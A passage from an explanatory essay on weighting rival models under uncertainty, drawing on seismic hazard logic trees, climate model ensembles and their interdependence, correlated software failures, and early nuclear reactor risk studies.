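Stacking also needs many observed outcomes of the kind the analyst wants to predict, which weather forecasters get every day. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, cite evidence that BMA also performs well in weather forecasting and suggest it for AI risk, although they note that the catastrophes in question have not occurred. When the event has not yet occurred, stacking fails more badly than BMA. After ten demands without a release, stacking gives structure A a weight of 1, because A has the lowest release probability and so would have predicted best, while BMA gives it 0.62. Stacking would give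 A the same weight after only one such demand.

A single release in 200 demands does not solve the problem, because any combination of models with an average release probability of 0.005 predicts that record equally well. Weights of 0.59 on A and 0.41 on B give this average, as do weights of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on C. The first combination would lead the owner to separate the power supplies, and the second to look for stray hoses.

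## Logic trees in earthquake hazard analysis

Few sites have a record of the strong shaking that engineers must design for, so seismologists can rarely use past cases to weight rival models. Instead they assign the weights by judgment and arrange the models in a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a disputed question, each branch is a possible answer with a weight, and each path is one complete model. OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, part of the manual for a hazard-calculation program, traces the method to a 1984 article by Kulkarni and colleagues. It dates the debate over the meaning of the weights and results to 2005.

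### What a seismic hazard analysis computes

A seismic hazard analysis estimates how often per year the shaking at a site will exceed a given level. It needs a model of the earthquake sources, which specifies where earthquakes occur, how large they are and how often they happen. It also needs a ground-motion model, which predicts how strongly each earthquake shakes the site. A common measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration (PGA). Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, give a simple form of ground-motion model:

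ln PGA = cM − d ln R + e + ε

Here M is the earthquake's magnitude, R is its distance, and c, d and e are constants. The term ε is chance scatter, since two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a site differently. The yearly frequency of shaking above level a from one source is then

ν(a) = ν₀ ∫∫ P(PGA > a | m, r) f(m) f(r) dm dr

where ν₀ is the yearly number of earthquakes above some minimum size, and f(m) and f(r) are the distributions of magnitude and distance. The analyst adds up ν(a) over all the sources, because several faults can shake the same site. Plotting the total against a gives a hazard curve.

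Designers usually choose a frequency, such as a 2 per cent chance in 50 years (about once in 2,475 years), and use the curve to find the corresponding level of shaking.

The hazard integral covers only chance variation. Each path through a logic tree combines one source model with one ground-motion model and produces its own hazard curve.

### A tree with six paths

In an invented example, a site lies near a single fault. Geologists disagree about whether the fault produces large earthquakes at a rate of 0.01 or 0.03 a year, and the analyst gives these rates weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Three ground-motion models give probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 that such an earthquake shakes the site beyond a certain level, and their weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. For each of the six paths through the tree, the analyst multiplies the rate by the probability and multiplies the two weights together.

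| Earthquakes per year | Probability of exceeding the level | Weight of path | Exceedances per year | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.0001 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.0003 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.0010 | 22% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.0009 | 18% |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0030 | 44% |

The weighted mean is 0.00081 a year, or about once in 1,200 years. The median is 0.0003, or once in 3,300 years, because the paths at or below that figure carry 54 per cent of the weight. The last path has 12 per cent of the weight but contributes 44 per cent of the mean.

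### Designing to the mean or to a percentile

Suppose the building code requires a design for shaking with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which is a frequency of about 0.0004 a year. The mean frequency of shaking above the level in the example is twice that, so an engineer who uses the mean has to design for stronger shaking. The median frequency is lower than 0.0004, so an engineer who uses the median could design for weaker shaking.

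Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defends the mean, as Robin McGuire and colleagues did in 2005. If the weights are probabilities, the rules of probability imply that the chance of exceeding the level is the mean. Estimates of average losses also need the mean. For example, Petersen, Shumway and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model*, cite a forecast that shaking damage to American buildings will cost an average of $14.7 billion a year. A median hazard would make such an estimate too low wherever a few severe paths raise the mean above the median.

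Others prefer percentiles. Zanetti and colleagues name Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, among the advocates and list the 85th and 90th percentiles among the candidates. In the small tree, these are 0.001 and 0.003, so moving from the 85th to the 90th triples the hazard.

The mean is sensitive to extreme branches. If the third ground-motion model gave a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.10, the mean would more than double to 0.0019 and the median would not change. This counts against the median if the analyst believes the extreme branch, and against the mean otherwise. In a small tree, the median can be sensitive to slight changes in the weights. If the weights on the two earthquake rates changed to 0.49 and 0.51, the median would triple to 0.0009, while the mean would rise only to 0.00091.

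Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (2015), explain the disagreement with coins. Tim has two coins that land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.3, and Tom has three with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If somebody picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random before every toss, 54 per cent of tosses will be heads in the long run. But if they toss the same unknown coin every time, the long-run share will be 30, 40, 70 or 80 per cent. An earthquake site is like the second case, because whichever model is right for it stays right. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean is not the true hazard and that analysts should report the whole distribution.

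For a single toss, 0.54 is the right probability in both cases, but the chance of two heads in a row is 0.29 if the coin changes and 0.33 if it does not. An owner deciding about one building can therefore use the mean, but a government with thousands of buildings designed from the same ground-motion models also needs to know the spread, because if the severe branch is right, it is right for all of them.

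### Trees for California and the United States

*Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 3 (UCERF3)*, by Field, Arrowsmith and colleagues, describes California's official earthquake forecast of 2014, which covers only the earthquake sources. The data release, *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3) Fault System Solutions*, contains 1,440 logic-tree paths. For each path, a computer searched ten times for earthquake rates that fitted the data, making 14,400 searches in total.

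The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) replaced its national model in 2023. Field, Milner and colleagues, in *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*, set out the source tree for the western states:

| Disputed question | Branches | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does each fault slip? | 5 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.26, 0.08, 0.02 |
| How do magnitude and slip depend on the size of a rupture? | 6 | equal |
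| What is the balance of larger and smaller earthquakes on a fault? | 5 | equal |
| How closely should the rates match evidence of prehistoric earthquakes? | 3 | equal |
| How strongly do the boundaries between fault segments stop ruptures? | 5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
| How often, where and how large are earthquakes away from the modelled faults? | 54 | unequal |

The last row combines four smaller forks with 3, 2, 3 and 3 branches. Multiplying all the counts would overstate the number of paths, because one of the settings for segment boundaries also fixes the balance between larger and smaller earthquakes.

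The number of paths is a poor measure of how much uncertainty a tree covers. UCERF3 had two versions of the fault map and two assumptions about how slip varies along a rupture. The 2023 team kept only one of each because the choice made no important difference to any hazard or loss measure they examined.

The fork for slip rates mattered much more. A review team had scored the five models on 15 measures and first recommended weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With these weights, the mean hazard was far above the median. Hazard is roughly proportional to slip rate, so Field and colleagues looked for faults where one model gave an extreme value. The worst case was the King Range fault in north-west California. The five models' median slip rate there was 0.014 centimetres a year, but the model with a weight of 0.1 gave 8.0, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the weighted mean of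 0.84.

The problem arose partly because the data could not determine some slip rates. If two parallel faults lie between the same two GPS stations, the stations measure the total movement but not how much occurs on each fault. A model may assign nearly all of it to one fault even though assigning nearly all of it to the other would fit the data equally well.

The team considered using the median slip rates or replacing the outliers, but chose the simplest remedy, which was to cut the weights of the two models with the most troublesome outliers from 0.1 to 0.02 and from 0.2 to 0.08. The share of faults with a mean slip rate more than twice the median fell from 12 to 5 per cent. On the King Range fault, the most extreme model still contributes 0.16 centimetres a year, over ten times the median.

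Field and colleagues concede that many of the outlying slip rates could be closer to the truth. They lowered the weights partly because of their effect on the mean, so the final weights do not reflect only how credible each model is. In effect, the team reported a mean but used the median to judge whether a mean was acceptable.

The tree also needs an assumption about which errors are correlated. The previous national model had three options for how steeply faults outside California dip into the ground. If the dip estimates for all faults are wrong in the same direction, this adds three branches, but if the errors for 100 faults are independent, it adds 3¹⁰⁰ combinations. Seismologists usually assume the errors are correlated. That is reasonable for one site, where a few nearby faults dominate the hazard, but Field and colleagues warn that it may exaggerate the uncertainty in statewide losses.

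### Overlaps, gaps and the meaning of a weight

Averaging over paths assumes that the branches at each fork are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that seismologists can meet both conditions in practice. Two values of one parameter exclude each other, but two ground-motion models that look different may rest on largely the same recordings. Suppose the three models in the small tree had equal weights, and the analyst added a near-copy of the most severe one and gave all four equal weights. The mean would rise by 29 per cent without any new evidence.

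Zanetti and colleagues point out that avoiding overlap between models makes it harder to avoid gaps. A short list of very different models avoids overlap but is more likely to leave gaps, while a long list is less likely to leave gaps but more likely to include models that overlap. They also distinguish two standards for a complete list. For a parameter, it seems reasonable to require the full range of realistic values. For models, they think it more plausible to require only those that the scientific literature has considered, so a tree can meet this standard and still omit the right model.

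UCERF3 had a gap of this kind. It kept the earthquake rates on each fault as close to the previous forecast as the other data allowed. Field and colleagues now think this constraint may have anchored the results inappropriately and limited the range of uncertainty. The fork for the balance of larger and smaller earthquakes replaced it.

Experts set the weights, and for nuclear sites they often follow the procedure of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC sets out in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. The experts do not all mean the same thing by a weight. Besides the probability that a model is correct and the probability that it is the best available, Zanetti and colleagues find a third reading in the literature, the probability that it is the one analysts should use. Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn use this third reading in a 2011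 article on branch weights, subtitled "Summing up to one is not enough".

Musson replies that the axioms of probability are an obstacle only for people who interpret a branch as a claim that its model is true. He treats a weight as the probability that a model is better than the others under consideration. This makes the list complete by definition, since one of the listed models must be the best, barring ties. But a weight defined this way does not justify the average unless the analyst also allows for the error that remains in each path.

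Marzocchi and colleagues treat the paths as a sample of the models that experts could reasonably have built, without requiring that one path be right. In this approach, which they call ensemble modelling, they use the sample to estimate a wider distribution of possible hazards. One way to estimate it is to fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with the same mean and variance as the results. For the small tree, the fitted curve has about 3 per cent of its probability above 0.003, the highest of the six results.

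They tried the method on a 15-path tree for the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna, where the curve fitted well. They note that, with only 15 results, there is a 13 per cent chance that the true value lies outside the range of those results. For two Californian cities, they used 7,200 results from a tree based on UCERF3. The curve fitted the results for Los Angeles but not those for Redding, which formed two separate clusters. An analyst who thinks the truth must lie in one of the clusters should keep both peaks. A single curve that fills the gap is more sensible if the models merely happen to represent two extremes, but the results alone cannot show which is the case.

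The ensemble reading also requires the models to be an unbiased sample, with weights that account for any similarity between them. If every model shares an error, the fitted curve will be centred on the wrong value. The curve's tail beyond the highest model result comes from the choice of curve, not from knowledge of earthquakes.

### From collections of models to a backbone

For ground motion, analysts traditionally filled a logic tree with published models from different regions. *On the use of logic trees for ground-motion prediction equations* explains that these models define shaking, distance and other quantities differently, so analysts have to convert them to common definitions before combining them. Analysts also have to decide which models apply to which places.

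Where analysts draw the boundary between regions can change the calculated hazard. *Updated Seismic Hazard Analyses for Nuclear Plants* (McGuire, Toro and colleagues, 2013), which covers plants in the central and eastern United States, used separate sets of equations for the middle of the continent and for the Gulf coast, where shaking is weaker at the same magnitude and distance. Under the old boundary, waves from the New Madrid faults, near the Mississippi, cross both regions on their way to Houston, and earlier studies had used the mid-continent equations for them. The new boundary put the whole route in the Gulf region, which lowered the calculated hazard at Houston from New Madrid.

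*Construction of a Ground-Motion Logic Tree through Host-to-Target Region Adjustments (2022)* reports that analysts of individual sites are rapidly abandoning collections of models in favour of a single "backbone" model. They start with a well-understood model and adjust it for the target region's earthquakes and rock, then for the ground at the site. Each uncertain adjustment is a fork in the tree. The study uses Chiou and Youngs's 2014 model, partly because its terms for the earthquake source and the path of the waves are separate enough to adjust one at a time.

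The small tree can be rebuilt this way by taking the model with an exceedance probability of 0.03 as the backbone and assuming that ε has a standard deviation of 0.6. Multiplying the predicted shaking by 1.43 raises the probability to 0.10, and multiplying it by 0.77 lowers it to 0.01. Branches of 0.77, 1 and 1.43 with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 therefore give the same six results as before.

These multipliers are adjustment factors on a reference model, placed inside a logic tree. They make overlaps and gaps easier to control, because the branches are values on a single scale and the analyst can choose a range wide enough to cover what seems possible. An expert can also answer "could shaking here be 40 per cent stronger?" more directly than "how applicable is this Californian model?". But all the branches have the backbone's form. If shaking in the target region fades with distance in a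 way the backbone cannot reproduce, a constant multiplier cannot correct the mismatch at every distance.

### Testing hazard maps against recorded shaking

Analysts can test a ground-motion model fairly well, because one earthquake produces recordings at many stations. McGuire and colleagues weighted their models partly by comparing them with recordings, including those from a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia in 2011. But many of the new recordings came from small earthquakes, which are a weaker guide to large ones.

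Testing the hazard itself is much harder. Zanetti and colleagues note that validating a hazard model would take thousands of years of data, but earthquake catalogues often cover only a few centuries. A map could therefore overstate the hazard because analysts misread the data, or understate it because the worst earthquake has not happened yet, and the record might not show either error.

Pooling records from many sites makes a hazard map somewhat easier to test. If the map is right, about 10 of 100 sites, on average, should have shaking above their 475-year level in a 50-year period. But one large earthquake can push dozens of neighbouring sites over that level together, and decades can then pass with almost none, so the count from a single period is weak evidence about whether the map is right.

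The choice between mean and percentiles also affects the tests. Suppose the site in the small tree had 1,000 years of records with three exceedances. The mean predicts 0.81, which makes the chance of three or more 4.9 per cent, so a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold would reject the model. But the tree gives 12 per cent of its weight to a path that predicts exactly three. Averaged over all six paths, the chance is 9.5 per cent, and the tree passes. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that testing only the mean can reject reliable models in this way, and cite examples of such testing from Italy, New Zealand and the United States.

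Petersen and colleagues report that the 2023 national model is consistent with the intensities in past ShakeMaps, the USGS's maps of how strongly earthquakes shook the ground. This is evidence against a large error in the model's estimates of more frequent shaking. However, they consider the model best defined for shaking that recurs every 475 to 10,000 years, and the observations at any one site include little or no shaking that rare. A logic tree with quite different weights on its extreme branches might also have matched the ShakeMaps.

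## Shared assumptions: when many models count as few

A seismologist who finds two nearly identical ground-motion models in a logic tree can drop one. Climate scientists have the same problem on a larger scale. They often work with ensembles, which are collections of models of the same system. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose phases CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 supplied simulations for successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). CMIP accepts models from any research centre willing to participate, and many of these models share code, data and assumptions. If they also share errors, thirty models may provide little more independent evidence than two.

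### What correlated errors do to an average

Suppose that n models predict the same quantity, that each model's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The first term comes from the error that the models have in common, which averaging cannot remove. The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate:

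nₑ = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

| Correlation r | 5 models | 30 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A shared error shifts every model's prediction by the same amount, so it does not appear in the differences between them. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance between the models averages only (1 − r)σ². Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, therefore divide the ensemble's variance by 1 − r. They tried four correlations on 15 models' predictions of temperature in the UK. The highest, 0.75, doubles the standard deviation. They did not know which correlation was right and thought it might even be 0.99, which would multiply the standard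 deviation by ten.

The assumed correlation can determine whether a forecast is worth using. Jewson and Hawkins (2010), in *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, compared two forecasts of winter rainfall in the UK, one using the average change predicted by 14 models and the other assuming no change. With a correlation of 0.75, a standard statistical criterion favoured the no-change forecast until about 2025.

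To estimate the correlation, Jewson and Hawkins suggested retuning each model on data up to 1980, then up to 1985, and so on, and comparing the resulting forecasts with what happened. By 2010, this would have produced only four 15-year forecasts per model.

### How climate models come to resemble each other

Some modelling groups build a new model by copying an old one and changing parts of it. Others reuse a single component, such as the ocean or the atmosphere. According to PCIC's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2024), a group may also rewrite a component from another group's published results. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) adds that groups read the same literature, evaluate their models against the same observations and borrow each other's parameterisations, simplified formulas for processes such as cloud formation that a model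 cannot simulate in detail. Even groups that never collaborate use similar physics and numerical methods, so *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (Huang, Hammerling and colleagues, 2020) considers it natural to expect correlated errors.

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) built a family tree of climate models using only the models' output. They compared how temperature or rainfall varied across space and time in each model, then grouped the most similar models step by step. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models with the same atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that most CMIP5 models were strongly tied to their predecessors. Agreement between CMIP5 and CMIP3 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between CMIP3 and a fresh set of models would be.

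In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) instead traced the history of the code through publications and documentation. They covered 167 models, which, according to Eos, the published version sorts into 12 main families. Three families supplied about 70 per cent of the model runs in CMIP6, up from 50 per cent in CMIP3. The largest families grew from code that was open to everyone or widely licensed, so a family's share of the ensemble partly reflects how easily other groups could obtain its code.

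The two kinds of tree need not match. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which Remmers and colleagues built a set of hydrological models with known code and tried to reconstruct the family tree from the output, but could not recover all of it.

### Counting the models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated the effective size of an ensemble of 24 CMIP3 models. For each model, they mapped the errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, for the climate of 1979 to 1999. They removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models, and then calculated the correlation between every pair of maps. From the eigenvalues λᵢ of the table of correlations, they calculated

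effective number = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This equals 24 if all the maps are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. The result was about 7.5, and a second method, based on how much the correlations between distant places vary, gave about 9. Adding a 25th model would have increased the information by only 1 to 1.5 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for an independent one.

But these estimates exclude the error common to all the models, which matters most for the accuracy of an average. When Pennell and Reichler left it in, the eigenvalue method gave only 3 to 4 effective models. Even this overstates how much averaging helps. If every pair of models has correlation r, the eigenvalue formula gives n / [1 + (n − 1) × r²]. A result of 3 to 4 for 24 models then implies a correlation of about 0.5, so the average is about as accurate as that of two independent models. All these estimates come from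 errors in simulating the recent climate, and errors in predictions for 2100 could be more strongly or more weakly correlated.

Near-copies can also shift a forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimates the chance of more than 2°C of warming above the preindustrial average if emissions follow a middling path. The probability was 0.72 with 13 selected models and 0.85 with all 24 available models, including the near-copies.

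Dependence between models can be defined in several ways, and no single definition would settle which models to count as copies. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) lists definitions based on the distance between outputs, the history of the models, shared components, correlated errors and statistical dependence in general.

### Where the truth lies relative to the models

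Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, distinguish two common interpretations of an ensemble. In the "truth plus error" interpretation, the models are scattered around the truth T:

xᵢ = T + eᵢ

If the errors eᵢ are independent with variance τ², the error of the average has variance τ²/n, which scientists could make as small as they liked by adding more such models.

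In the "exchangeable" interpretation, the real climate is like one more model. The models and the truth are all scattered around a common centre μ:

xᵢ = μ + eᵢ and T = μ + e₀

Adding models makes the estimate of μ more precise, but the truth still lies some distance from μ. The error of the average has variance τ²(1 + 1/n), which never falls below τ². Any two models' errors, xᵢ − T and xⱼ − T, share the term e₀, so their correlation is 0.5. Under this interpretation, averaging any number of models reduces the error variance by less than averaging two models with independent errors would.

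Sansom and colleagues reject both interpretations because adding models does not bring scientists arbitrarily close to the truth, and because the Earth differs from a computer model in ways that models do not differ from each other. They therefore let the truth lie further from the centre than a typical model does, by a factor κ of at least 1. The table applies each interpretation to 30 models of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. It uses the standard deviation of 0.73°C that Kuma and colleagues report for CMIP5 models.

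| Interpretation | Error variance of the average | Correlation of errors | Standard error with 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth plus error | τ² / n | 0 | 0.13°C |
| Exchangeable | τ² (1 + 1/n) | 0.5 | 0.74°C |
| Common error, κ = 2 | τ² (4 + 1/n) | 0.8 | 1.47°C |

Observations of the present climate can partly test whether the models are scattered around the truth or the truth is like another model. In the first case, an observation should nearly always fall near the middle of the ensemble. In the second, it is equally likely to take any rank, from below the lowest model to above the highest. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves found that observations were spread fairly evenly over the ranks in CMIP3. In their blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (julesandjames, 2010), they argued that widespread claims that the ensemble was too narrow rested on fundamentally flawed methods.

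Their result is strong evidence against "truth plus error" but weaker evidence that the ensemble is wide enough for predictions. Modellers can see the present climate while they tune their models, and Jewson and Hawkins warn that a good fit to the past may not carry over to the future. The value of κ for the future remains a judgement. Huang and colleagues could not estimate it from their data and set it to 1.

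*Modelling Complexity* (2011) raises a more basic objection to the usual practice of treating an ensemble's mean as the truth and its standard deviation as the uncertainty. Doing so assumes that the models are equivalent random draws from one process, which they are not.

### A rule for performance and similarity

In 2017, Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a rule that gives more weight to models that match observations and less to models that resemble others. The weight of model i is proportional to

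wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)]

where the sum runs over every other model j. Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, so the numerator is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the match gets worse. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. An exact copy of model i adds 1 to the denominator, and a very different model adds almost nothing. The denominator is therefore a count of how many models are effectively the same as model i, including itself.

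For example, suppose three models match the observations equally well, models 1 and 2 are identical, and model 3 is very different. Models 1 and 2 each get a weight of 0.25, and model 3 gets 0.5. If models 1 and 2 were at a distance of σ_D from the observations and model 3 were at 1.5σ_D, model 3's weight would fall to 0.22 and the other two would each get 0.39.

The analyst has to choose σ_D and σ_S. A small σ_D gives nearly all the weight to a few models, while a large one makes performance irrelevant. A small σ_S discounts only near-copies, and a very large one makes all the models count as equally similar.

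Knutti and colleagues tested the rule with a "perfect model" experiment. The analyst pretends that one model is the real world, weights the others by how well they match its simulated past, and checks their predictions against its simulated future. *Climate Model Dependence and the Ensemble Dependence Transformation of CMIP Projections* (2015) uses the same method to check a correction for dependence. In 2020, Lukas Brunner and colleagues tested a weighted CMIP6 ensemble by treating CMIP5 models as the real world, and found that weighting improved the predictions by about 17 per cent on average. However, the model treated as the real world shares the assumptions common to all the models, so the test cannot detect an error they all share.

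Other results give less support to weighting models by performance. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than the whole ensemble. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nadja Herger and colleagues, which found that choosing models by performance alone could give a worse average than choosing them at random. According to Kuma and colleagues, Haughton and colleagues found that weighting by performance improved the average but worsened the variance estimate, while weighting by dependence improved both. Sansom and colleagues cite work by Andreas Weigel and colleagues showing that inaccurate weights can give worse results than equal ones.

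Another objection to discounting similar models is that they may agree because they are right. Kuma and colleagues point out that a group may base its model on another because the other is good, and that penalising the copy would keep the ensemble from converging on the best physics. Unrelated models can also produce similar results. Abramowitz and colleagues see no clear case for calling two models dependent if their results lie close together with the observations between them.

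Abramowitz and colleagues would require models to be independent only where observations do not settle how to represent a process. Sharing an untested cloud formula may make two models dependent in a harmful sense, but sharing well-tested equations for air flow does not. The distance Sᵢⱼ compares only the models' final output, so it does not separate these two kinds of similarity. An analyst who knows the history of the code can at least check whether two similar models share a cloud scheme.

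### The hot models of CMIP6

Several CMIP6 models have climate sensitivities well above the IPCC's assessed likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. They raised the ensemble mean to 3.78°C, from 3.30°C in CMIP5. A scientist who weighted every model equally would therefore have raised the estimate by almost half a degree. The IPCC based its own estimate on several kinds of evidence instead of the simple model mean, though it used such means elsewhere in the same report.

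The rise could have come from new physics in many models or from many copies of a few sensitive ones. To test this, Kuma and colleagues gave the oldest ancestor in each family equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants at each branch. This reduced the gap between the CMIP5 and CMIP6 means from 0.47 to 0.06°C, so repeated code may account for much of the rise. In two families, descended from British and French models, every CMIP6 model was more sensitive than the average.

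But the same weights widened another gap between the generations: the difference in how strongly a doubling of carbon dioxide traps heat grew from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square metre. Giving each institution or country equal weight, as a proxy for code history, made the generations differ more in their climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. Closing a gap between generations does not show that either mean is right, especially when newer models descend from older ones.

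Performance weights lower the warming estimates more directly. Brunner and colleagues used Knutti's rule with observed temperatures and found that the hottest models tended to get low weights. Under very high emissions, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7°C. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues advised against simple averages of CMIP6 models and suggested using only those whose warming rates fit the IPCC's assessment. Kuma and colleagues caution that a model can match past temperatures because its errors cancel out, and that performance weights can exclude an unusual model that is still plausible.

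More recent work still disagrees about how to weight models. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights CMIP6 models by how well they predict observations held back from the fitting. It also describes a 2023 comparison of methods that ranged from equal weights to a scheme that discounts models with similar predictions of the future. That scheme keeps copies from dominating the ensemble, but it also penalises models that agree because the evidence supports their shared prediction. Weights based on performance alone count two identical models twice.

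Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly the CMIP5 models in each pair depend on each other. Compared with the simple average, their method lowered the projected temperature for 2070–2100 by about 0.8°C in central North America and raised it by about 0.5°C in East Asia. Both changes were small compared with the 90 per cent intervals, which were 3 to 6°C wide.

### Programs that failed together

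John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) that errors can be correlated even when people share no code and do not communicate. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. If failures were independent, two programs would rarely fail on the same input.

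Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. At least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs.

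Some students made the same mistake at the same difficult point. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

Voting would still have helped, but much less than if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed about 700 times in a million. If a vote among three programs fails whenever at least two of them fail, a randomly chosen trio would have failed about 37 times in a million, compared with about once if failures were independent.

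The correlation behind this difference is only about 0.02. Three programs with that correlation would be worth 2.9 independent ones under the formula for averages, but that formula describes the accuracy of an average. A system that depends on several rare failures not coinciding is far more sensitive to correlation. In structure B of the three-barrier plant, the correlation between barrier failures is only about 0.09, yet a release is ten times as likely as under structure A.

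The size of the effect in this experiment may not apply elsewhere, because the programmers were students and all worked on one problem. But writing the programs separately did not make their failures independent.

### When agreement is evidence

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that if models with different simplifications all give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010) argues that climate scientists need to assess whether their models are independent in this way.

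Agreement among models should raise confidence more when the models would be less likely to agree if the result were false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and each model supports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The last column of the table adds a 10 per cent chance that all the models share an assumption that makes them support the claim whether or not it is true.

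| Number of models, all in agreement | Probability of the claim if models are independent | Probability with a possible shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.66 |

In the last column, agreement among more than three models makes the claim less likely. If ten independent models each miss a true claim one time in five, they will seldom all support it, so unanimity suggests that they share the assumption.

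In 2011 the philosopher Wendy Parker concluded that the arguments she considered did not show that agreement among the climate models of the time made a prediction likely to be true, or even justified much more confidence in it. Elisabeth Lloyd is more favourable. She argues that climate models share a core, the warming effect of greenhouse gases, while varying in other assumptions, and that observations support many of their separate parts. On her account, agreement supports the core because the evidence for it includes more than the number of models that agree.

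Their positions are compatible if the claim is specific enough. Scientists have evidence from physics and observation that greenhouse gases warm the planet, and Jewson and Hawkins do not think the models' dependence on one another casts doubt on the direction of change. But agreement on the amount of warming is weaker evidence if it depends on a cloud formula that the models share.

When models agree, an assessor can therefore ask which of their assumptions differed. In the nuclear benchmark on digital protection systems, the six teams had settled together how to group the components before they did the calculation, so their agreement was good evidence that they had calculated correctly, but not that the grouping was correct. Their results were also close whether or not they treated the two subsystems as independent, so the agreement could not show which assumption was right.

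## Scenarios and pathways that no model contains

Rival models can all leave out the same pathway. No weighting of the models can then account for it, because the weights on the listed models add up to 1 and a pathway that none of them contains gets no weight. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reviewed the first large risk model of a nuclear plant. It noted that averaging over models is valid only if the list of models is exhaustive, and that such a list is too hard to draw up in practice.

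### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

Norman Rasmussen of MIT led about 60 people for three years on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). They screened thousands of accident paths and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, give or take a factor of 5. They conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the risk. They thought so partly because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, so they could work backwards from the ways fuel can melt.

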